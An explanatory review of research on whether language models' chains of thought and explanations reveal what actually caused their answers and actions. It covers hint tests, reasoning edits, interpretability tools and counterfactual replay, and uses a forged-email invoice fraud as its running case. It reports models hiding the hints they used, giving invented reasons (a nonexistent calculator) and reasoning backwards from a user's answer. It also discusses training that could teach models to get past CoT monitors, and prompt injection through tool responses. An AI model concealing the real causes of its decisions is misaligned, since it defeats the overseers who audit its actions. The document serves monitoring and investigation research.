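Turpin and colleagues brought this approach to language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading features to test questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features swayed the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied a similar test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed their design:

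1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of kept cases in which the model mentions the hint. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, using six kinds of hint and questions from two academic tests. Surprisingly, chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. When training led a model to exploit hints more often for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

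Young tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the overall disclosure rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint also mattered:

| What the hint tells the model | Switched answers | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
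| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

A sixth hint moved the target answer to the first position, a cue similar to the one in the stocking experiment. It rarely changed an answer, and Young left it out of these totals.

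### Have disclosure rates risen?

Much of the large apparent rise since 2025 could come from the method. Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier 39%. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more text as an acknowledgment, and that the provider may have updated the model. Comparisons within Young's test are fairer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points higher than R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than the older QwQ-32B.

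Newer models do not always disclose more. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They measured how often a model followed a simple hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it gave the hinted answer with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for both gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b, and 38 points for GPT-5.5.

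The result also depends on what counts as disclosure. When a Claude model judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9%. When any match for phrases such as "professor believes" counted, the rate was 97.3%. Much of the reasoning apparently mentioned the professor without giving the opinion as a reason for the answer. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored all 10,276 cases in three ways and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. An investigator who searches a transcript for the name of the forged email's sender is using the loosest kind of test.

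These rates describe the chain of thought, which customers often never see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for hint-related words in both the reasoning and the final answer in 10,506 cases:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

*Lie to Me* reports a similar count, in which gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. An entry in a payment log or a closing message is more like an answer than like reasoning, so the figures for answers are more relevant to such records.

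### What the hint test can miss

The test penalizes omissions but not false causes, and nothing in its design corresponds to the twirling weight. A model that listed everything in its context as a reason would get a perfect score, although its explanations would be useless.

A model can also switch answers by chance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without any hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the right answer, the test would have counted those 16 as cases where the model used the hint without mentioning it. Young's hints point to wrong answers picked at random, which makes such coincidences less likely, but he asked each question only once with each hint.

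Keeping only the switched answers also discards most of the data. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many did not mention the cue. An investigator may need those cases too. If an agent read a malicious instruction and rejected it, the company would still want to know that someone had sent it.

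Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make a more basic objection. A model's computation is spread over many parallel operations, and any account of it in sentences has to leave things out, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that this can happen when the hint tilts the reasoning towards an answer and the reasoning then really produces it, so that the text is not a mere rationalization.

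This is a good reason not to call every omission deceptive, but it helps an investigator less. The invoice agent's log entry was also incomplete without being false, and it left out the forged email.

### Editing the reasoning

Other researchers leave the question alone and change the model's reasoning. If the answer stays the same after someone has altered a step, the step may have been unnecessary. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example that shows why this inference is risky. A model has written that a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more, so she has 8. The researchers change the step so that she buys 7 and has 12. The model can then do one of three things:

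- continue with 8, as if the edit were not there
- point out that the problem says 3, and return to 8
- continue with 12

The first two give the same final answer, but only the first suggests that the model was not using the step. In the second, the model read the step closely enough to find the error.

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied such edits to an agent based on GPT-4o. He had a model rewrite the first reasoning step to contradict the original, then let the agent continue. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the similarity S of the old and new final answers between 0 and 1. The faithfulness score is

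φ = 1 − S.

In a question about global warming, the altered first step was a denial that humans had caused climate change. The agent still reached nearly the same conclusion as before (S = 0.9698), giving a score of only 0.0302. Khanzadeh takes this as confirmation that the reasoning was a post-hoc justification. He reports such failures in 92% of general knowledge cases, 96% of science cases and 20% of mathematics cases.

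The contrast between mathematics and the other subjects is plausible, but the similarity score is a poor guide to whether an answer changed in a way that matters. Two payment orders that differ only in the account number are almost identical as text, and a judge could well give them a score near 1. A long answer about the climate could reverse one important claim and keep the rest. Khanzadeh also gives no scores for repeated runs without an edit, so readers can't tell how similar the answers would be if nothing had been edited.

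The sample is also unclear. The paper describes a set of 500 queries but bases its overall failure rate of 76.7% on 30 reasoning traces. If each trace was edited once, rates of 92%, 96% and 20% would require groups of at least 12, 23 and 5 traces, a total of 40, which is more than the 30 traces used for the overall rate.

A larger problem is that the agent wrote all the later steps anew. Khanzadeh observes that in those steps it often identified the contradiction and returned to its original view. This is the second response in the apple example. It shows that one false sentence could not override what the model had learned about the climate, which most users would welcome. The reasoning as a whole may still have affected the answer, because the correction was part of it.

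Other designs avoid this problem but have problems of their own:

| Treatment of the later steps | What an unchanged answer may mean |
|---|---|
| The model writes them again | It did not need the edited step, or it corrected the error |
| The researchers delete them | It did not need the step, or it solved the problem again from the question |
| The researchers keep them | It did not need the step, or it copied the answer from a later line |

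*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) deletes the later steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines cases where they remain and the last one reads "The answer is X." Models with 3 to 32 billion parameters tended to repeat that answer instead of working it out from the earlier steps. An edit to an early step then appears harmless even if the model needed that step when it first wrote the solution.

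The locked-file experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* showed that editing an agent's reasoning can also change what it does. In a harder version, the log gave a file's initial state and then reported a change. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to rely on the outdated state. It moved the file in 17 pairs of logs when the file was now locked, but in only 4 when it was now unlocked. When researchers supplied reasoning written for the unlocked version, the model moved the locked file in 39 pairs. With that reasoning held fixed, changing the log altered the decision in at most two pairs.

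### When a task is too hard to do silently

The result of the file experiment is consistent with METR's argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model that reads "the answer is A" can use the hint without writing about it. But if using the hint requires a calculation that the model cannot do without writing, the calculation has to appear in the text. The hints that METR reused from earlier experiments could all be used without writing out a calculation.

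METR wrote 131 clues, some plain and some in the form of puzzles. In one, two colleagues discuss by email a brainteaser in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and 8 inches remain. Adding 4 to the pasta's original length gives the answer, 15. To measure how much a model needed its reasoning to work out each clue, METR asked it for the answer immediately, with no working. The main questions were mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the model had failed each of them in all of ten attempts. If it solved one when it had a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

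Among 21,272 runs in which three models had clues they could not use without reasoning, METR found only three where the model might have neither shown the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

This standard is looser than the one in the hint test. Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, and a model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as a success because the steps are visible, although the dream is a false source. The standard is sensible for an investigator, who can ignore the dream and find the same numbers in the clue. Investigators can match fragments of the reasoning to the context even when the model misstates its source.

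METR also gave OpenAI's o3 model the mathematics problem and the solver's reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used one. o3 identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged only 3.8% of those without. It did nearly as well on easy clues that the solver had not mentioned, probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a derivation. The false alarms would still be a burden in ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 runs involved a clue, o3 would flag about 99 of them, along with about 376 runs that had no clue.

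METR acknowledges limits to the experiment. Models usually ignored the clues, so the researchers had to instruct them forcefully to use the clues. The runs with clues used problems the model could not solve, while the runs without clues used problems it could, so the detector may partly have been responding to difficulty. Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their reasoning, with little success on hard clues, but METR did not try training models to hide it.

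Dhoot and Hao's results support the argument across more models. Their complex hints required a calculation, such as finding the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4. Silent use of these hints was at most 5 points above the rate without a hint. Dhoot and Hao caution that some models may have been unable to work the hints out, or less inclined to follow them.

Dhoot and Hao also found that a task may require written reasoning from one model but not from another. Most of the models needed written working to multiply numbers of several digits, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. As models improve, fewer tasks may therefore require visible reasoning. For now, models often write out steps they could skip, and Dhoot and Hao found no combination of model and task with concealment above 30%. They think further training could stop models from writing out unnecessary steps, particularly if it rewarded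 models for getting past a monitor.

### Easy and hard choices in one run

An agent's run usually includes some choices that need working out and some that don't. Suppose the invoice agent has to work out the amount due from three invoices, a credit note and a late fee. It will probably write down the arithmetic, and an investigator can trace each figure to a document. Copying an account number from an email takes no working, and neither does skipping a phone call because a message says it can wait. The forger only needs the agent to take these easy steps, so a transcript could contain a page of reliable reasoning about the amount and nothing about why the money went to a new account.

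An agent committing fraud by splitting a payment into smaller ones to stay below an approval limit would have to track amounts, dates and accounts over many steps. METR expects such planning to leave readable traces, but expects simpler behaviour, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a résumé, to leave few or none.

An agent's visible reasoning can still fail to explain its decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* studied agents playing poker in a simulator that has a correct action for every decision. In about a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's interpretable errors, the agent restated a rule and estimated the inputs correctly, then drew a conclusion that contradicted the rule. When it misapplied its rule, it erred on the side of caution 99.5% of the time. This consistency suggests that something outside the stated rule was affecting the decisions.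 An investigator can look for such contradictions without rerunning the agent, by applying the stated rule to the stated inputs and comparing the result with what the agent did.

Explanations are also less useful for predicting a model's other answers when the model writes them after answering. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), GPT-5-mini predicted how three small models would answer a second question about a passage. Seeing a model's explanation of its first answer raised the share of exact predictions by 3 to 4 points if the model had written it after answering, and by 18 to 24 points if the model had reasoned before answering. Much of this benefit came from information about the passage rather than the particular model, since reasoning from one model, Llama-3-8B, improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by an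 average of 18. An agent that fills in its log after making a payment is writing the less informative kind of explanation.

### How little silence proves

Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the email decided the account and that it did not. The agent's explanation does not mention the email. Let d be the disclosure rate, meaning the probability that the explanation names the email if the email was the cause, and assume the agent never names it falsely. Silence then changes the odds as follows:

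odds after = odds before × (1 − d).

With an invented disclosure rate of 40%, even odds become 0.6 to 1, so the probability that the email was the cause falls only from 50% to 37.5%. Other invented rates give:

| Disclosure rate | Probability after silence, starting from 50% | Probability after silence, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 43% | 87% |
| 40% | 37.5% | 84% |
| 70% | 23% | 73% |
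| 95% | 5% | 31% |

The second starting point is closer to the invoice case, because the account number appeared nowhere else before the payment. Even if an agent disclosed such causes 95% of the time, the probability that one it didn't mention had influenced it would still be almost one in three.

Reading more of the agent's statements may not help much. If the log entry and the closing message both omit the email, the investigator cannot multiply by (1 − d) twice, because the two omissions may have the same cause. There is also no published rate to use for d, since the hint tests measured answers to examination questions and their rates varied widely with the model, the hint and the judge. To get a rate for the invoice agent, someone would have to plant harmless changes of bank details in its mailbox, use repeated runs to find which ones changed its payments, and count how often those changes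 appeared in its log.

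## Looking inside the model for the cause it did not report

Hint tests and edits to the reasoning show how changes in the text affect a model's answer, but not how the model gets from the text to the answer. Interpretability researchers study this by examining activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. If they can follow the steps that led to an answer, they can compare those steps with the ones the model gives when asked.

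*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) makes this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. Far more capable models have replaced it, but two of the paper's cases show clearly how a model's explanation can differ from its computation.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because they typically respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity that often match a recognizable idea, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5". An attribution graph shows which features led to a particular piece of output, and through which other features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

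1. Train a second network to reproduce what the model's neurons compute, using features of which only a few are active at a time. The network for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run a prompt through the model and record the active features. Wherever they fail to reproduce the model's numbers, add a correction, so that the copy gives exactly the same output for this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The direct contribution is a·w, where a is the activity of the earlier feature and w is the strength of the connection.
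4. Remove features that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. Label the remaining features by reading text that activates them, and group those that play the same role.

The graph is only a hypothesis, because the copy may reach the same output as the original model by different steps. To test it, the researchers return to the original model, suppress a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. An investigator who deletes an email from an agent's context is running the same kind of test on an input.

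### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. The graph shows two parallel paths that together produce this answer. One estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60", which gives a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer, but the graph shows a different one. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add by a separate process. Much as in Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, the explanation describes a plausible method whether or not the model used it.

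Interventions provide good evidence that the two paths are separate, but they don't establish exactly how each one works. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. The size estimate was unchanged, but the last digit was now that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

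In the second case, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It cannot calculate such a cosine directly. The user mentioned that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out working that gave the cosine as 0.8, and 0.8 × 5 is 4.

In the graph, features for the user's suggested answer, 4, and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to features for 4 / 5 = 0.8. The written steps go from the cosine to the answer, but the model had worked backward from the suggested answer to the cosine it needed. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8.

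The researchers also changed the number the user suggested, and Haiku's working consistently ended at the new number. In a similar problem that used the square root of 0.64, which Haiku could calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. Changing the suggestion doesn't require looking inside the model, and it is enough to show that Haiku's answer to the first problem depended on the suggestion. The graph also shows that an intermediate step came from the conclusion it seemed to support. An investigator who read only the working would see an ordinary calculation.

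When it was not given a suggested answer, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, although Lindsey and colleagues could not rule out that their method had missed one.

### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

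Part of the problem is that the copy can behave differently from the model it stands in for. Ameisen and colleagues tested a copy of a small research model on words that the model predicted correctly but without great confidence. Before they added any corrections, the copy chose the same next word, or piece of a word, as the model only 50% of the time. The corrections make the copy's output match the model's for a given prompt, but nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. The copy also becomes less reliable as the effects of an intervention spread through later layers of the model.

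The graphs also take the model's attention weights as given, so they can show that information moved from one part of the text to another but not why. In the cosine case, Lindsey and colleagues could not explain why Haiku used the user's suggestion at all. An investigator of the forged email might likewise see from a graph that the account number passed from the email to the payment, but not why the model took it from there.

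Scale is another obstacle. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections before pruning, and an agent's context may be very long. The method also requires access to the model's internals. Outside researchers can use *circuit-tracer*, a free package, but only on models for which someone has already trained the features. A company that uses Claude through the API would have to ask Anthropic to run the analysis.

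### Newer tools that describe activations in words

Later methods try to make activations readable without a graph. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that does not need a question. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, and training rewards a close match. Researchers measure the match as

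1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation),

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

The researchers used the tool on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to repeat another case from the 2025 work. Haiku had planned the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the second line of a couplet, and the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 did the same. To test this, they edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words, and used the edited text to alter the model's activations. The change succeeded in about half of the attempts.

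Their case of a misreported tool result is closer to an agent investigation. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out 491 while reading the question. An attribution graph supported this and showed that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's. If the tool had returned 491, the log would have looked like an agent passing on a tool's result, and a reader could easily have named the tool as the source of an answer the model already had.

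### How a description can invent a cause

Training an autoencoder rewards descriptions that help reconstruct an activation, whether or not they are true. A description with enough useful information can therefore score well even if it also contains false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool often made false claims about the text the model had just read. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' Opus 4.6 results, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with only 28% of claims about people or other named things and 24% of claims about details.

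*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how far the score can rise without true descriptions. Before the main training, an autoencoder learns from sample descriptions written by Claude. For one version, the experimenters asked Claude to make every statement false. They then trained both versions in the same way on the small model Qwen2.5-7B:

| Sample descriptions | Reconstruction score | Claims about the text that were right |
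|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The scores are almost equal, although almost everything one tool produced was false. The false samples usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have supplied much of the information needed for reconstruction. The model and training set were small, and even the normal version was much less accurate than Anthropic's tool. But the result shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee that a description is true.

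A reader can check claims about the text against the text itself, but can't check claims about what the model was considering in the same way. If a description of the invoice agent's activations mentioned the manager's impatience just before the agent skipped the phone call, it might reflect something that affected the decision, or it might be a guess prompted by the same message the investigator can read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to themes that recur over several words, and check important findings by other methods.

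### Testing whether the tools reveal causes

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether such tools help to identify causes that researchers had not planted. They first collected odd behaviour from models' replies to prompts, most of which came from real conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the parameters were named "a" and "b" instead, it made the error in 1 of 30.

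Claude Opus 4.6 found most of these causes by editing prompts and rerunning the models, typically with 10 to 15 experiments per case. The researchers turned the results into counterfactual claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To leave a clear margin, they counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false only if it was at most 15. The false claims were plausible, since Opus had considered each of those edits worth testing.

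A second model, the predictor agent, then read the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could not edit the prompt or run the model again. In some conditions it could call one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into features with short labels.

The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For 1,294 claims about Gemma, the results were:

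| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The tools also did not help with claims about a second model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more calls made no difference.

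Without a tool, Opus 4.8 correctly judged 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. With the natural language autoencoder, it correctly judged 63% and 81%. Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of claims of each kind, fell from about 73.5% to 71.5%. The tool mostly made Opus 4.8 more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, and Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would not matter. With only the transcript, it had leaned slightly towards the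 right answer.

The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide a peculiar behaviour. The activations of such models can contain something that appears nowhere in the prompt, so it stands out. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually part of the context, which the predictor already has. The study did not test attribution graphs, which do trace connections between features. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding causes may require that kind of access.

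### Why not just run the experiment?

Karvonen and colleagues remark that a good score on their test is of no use in itself, because anyone who can query the model could run the counterfactual directly instead of predicting the result. They got the correct answers by editing prompts and counting what happened. A whole investigation in the study cost only one or two dollars in fees for the investigating model.

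The test is meant to stand in for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Anthropic has used interpretability tools on Claude Mythos 5 to study that question. Nobody can check the tools' results on such questions, so their failure on questions with known answers is a reason for caution. For the forged email, running the model again without the email is clearly the better choice, because reading activations already requires running the model on the transcript, and anyone who can do that can usually remove the email first.

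Such experiments can also expose a false reason in a chain of thought. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Like the shoppers who judged identical stockings, the model gave a sensible reason but did not mention its choice's position.

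### Can models report their own states?

There is some evidence that models can report on their internal states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite experiments by Lindsey in which researchers inserted a pattern into a model's activations, and the model could sometimes report the pattern's content. But a model that detects an inserted pattern may still be unable to identify what caused one of its answers.

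Karvonen and colleagues tried training models to do that, using the results of their edits. They then tested the models on online posts about personal disputes, in which the user had added an opinion about who was in the wrong. The opinion had changed the model's answer in half of the cases and made little difference in the other half. The table gives the share of cases in which the reply treated the opinion as a cause, with separate training for each question:

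| Who replied, and to which question | Opinion changed the answer | Opinion made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B: would the answer change without the opinion? | 100% | 100% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B: same question | 82% | 9% |
| Opus 4.8, reading the transcript: same question | 67% | 12% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B: why this answer? | 1% | 1% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B: same question | 84% | 82% |
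| Opus 4.8, reading the transcript: same question | 100% | 100% |

The untrained model's replies depended entirely on the question. It would always have answered yes if an investigator asked whether the opinion mattered, but would almost never have mentioned the opinion if asked for a reason. Training made the yes-or-no answers much more accurate. On the open question, it mainly taught the model to give the opinion as its reason, whether or not the opinion had mattered.

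Even the improvement on the yes-or-no question might come from learning how similar models tend to behave, which an outsider could also learn, rather than from introspection. To separate these possibilities, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. A model with private access to its own states should predict itself better than the other model can, but neither model did.

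Other results conflict. Karvonen and colleagues report that Binder and colleagues found no such advantage in an earlier hint experiment, while Li and colleagues did find one using the same two models as the new study. The advantage may be fragile, or it may take more training to appear when the task is varied. Either way, an agent's account of itself needs the same testing as an outsider's account of the agent.

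Measuring what influenced an answer can help a reader more than the model's own account. In their study of small models answering questions about a passage, Hong and Roth also altered the passage to find which sentence had most influenced each answer. Naming that sentence improved predictions of the model's other answers by 10 to 17 points, far more than an explanation the model wrote after answering did.

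## Testing a cause by running the agent again from a saved point

When an agent fails at a task, investigators usually read the transcript and look for the step where it went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution, and they now often have a language model do the reading. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard test for it, Who&When, which contains failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error.

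### Naming the decisive step from a transcript

The definition of a decisive error describes an experiment. In the formal version given by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, one takes a failed run, keeps everything before step t, replaces the action at t with a correct one and lets the system continue. If the new run succeeds, the action at t was a decisive error. A run can contain several, so the judge has to find the earliest:

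t* = min {t : the run succeeds once the action at t is corrected}.

However, the annotators worked from logs, as do most judges. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Who Broke the System?* that their judge, AgentLocate, does not run the corrected version but approximates the result by reasoning about the log. They also object to rerunning because changing one step alters later prompts and tool results, which can make the conclusions unstable. This is a real difficulty, but an investigator can measure the instability by repeating the runs, which is not possible with a single verdict.

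In 2025, the best method that Zhang and colleagues tried found the right step in only about 14% of runs. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, tested eight methods with three recent models: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. They also used a newer test, *Who&When Pro* (2026), whose developers know where each of its 12,326 runs went wrong because they caused the failure. They replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and inserted an error there. The table gives the range across the three models for naming the exact step:

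| Method | Who&When, 184 runs | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole transcript | 15–18% | 68–72% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 76–80% |

DeFA first maps which steps used which earlier content, then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, a web agent retrieved a film ranking, a second agent left out *Demon Slayer* when it compared two lists, and the final answer was five films instead of six. DeFA correctly traced the error to the comparison. Reading the record is enough in a case like this, because anyone can check the comparison against the retrieved table.

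The higher scores on Who&When Pro do not show that judges are good at finding causes. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step without seeing any other. It found the inserted error in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95% of runs of another. In one of those errors, the agent announced that a book was ready to be placed although it had not found the book. Recognizing this error should require seeing an earlier step, but the classifier caught it without one, partly by giving weight to words such as "already" and "now". GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored 56% to 59% on the 311 runs and did not seem to rely on such cues. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of the agents' own errors, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of inserted errors and 55% of the agents' own. The results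 on agents' own errors are more relevant to an investigator of a real incident.

Human labels can also be unreliable. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 Who&When cases and found the official label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans in turn, each with its own mistakes, and in seven the reviewers saw no clear error at the marked step. A single decisive step may not exist. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) checked at each point in 596 failed runs whether the remaining correct actions could still produce the required result, and found a point where this went from possible to impossible in only 66 runs.

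In the invoice case, a judge would easily identify the decisive error, which was the agent's request for a payment to the new account. But the company can already see that request in its log. It wants to know which text in the context led the model to make it.

### Changing only the history

Counting what finished runs have in common does not answer that question either, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found. They used ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents, to study which route harmful text takes when it leads to an unsafe action. In 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify, the text arrived in a response from a service the agent had called. But ActBench's developers had used that route in 84.6% of the classified tasks, so the high share does not show that agents are especially likely to act on harmful text in such responses. After they adjusted for the type of attack and the behaviour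 it aimed at, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, where 1 means no difference between routes.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to continue the same agent from a saved point with one thing in its history changed. This means saving both the world the agent acts on, such as files and databases, and the internal state of the running software. They describe four kinds of change:

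| Change to the history | Example in the invoice case | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair an error ("healed history") | Put the supplier's true account number in the email | Whether the false number redirected the payment |
| Keep the words but change their source ("provenance swap") | Attribute the announcement to the manager | Whether the agent responds to who sent it |
| Substitute harmless text of equal length ("placebo") | Replace the email with a notice of holiday opening hours | Whether the email's content mattered, apart from its length |
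| Insert an error ("counterfactual injection") | Add the forged email to a run that never had it | Whether the email is enough to redirect a payment |

In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, Liu and colleagues had models play 80 rounds of a game in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. One model cooperated 6.9% of the time. When the researchers replaced the records of all but two rounds with invented records of cooperation, the figure rose to 97.4%. Editing the record was enough to change the model's behaviour, although weaker models responded less.

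Few studies of agent failure restore a running state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI agents classify 41 papers on agent failure from summaries. One agent found a single paper that restored a running state and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

### The same claim under another source label

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, carried out a provenance swap with false statements. They inserted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept the tasks in which the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the other conditions, they also presented the identical claim as a user's message, a calculator's result or an entry in the system's memory. These are the rates at which some of the models explicitly rejected the claim:

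| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Also from the user | Also from a tool | Also from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

Chen and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and task, with 30 tasks each. In ten of the combinations, at least one new label raised the rate significantly, and the largest increase in each ranged from 23 to 93 points.

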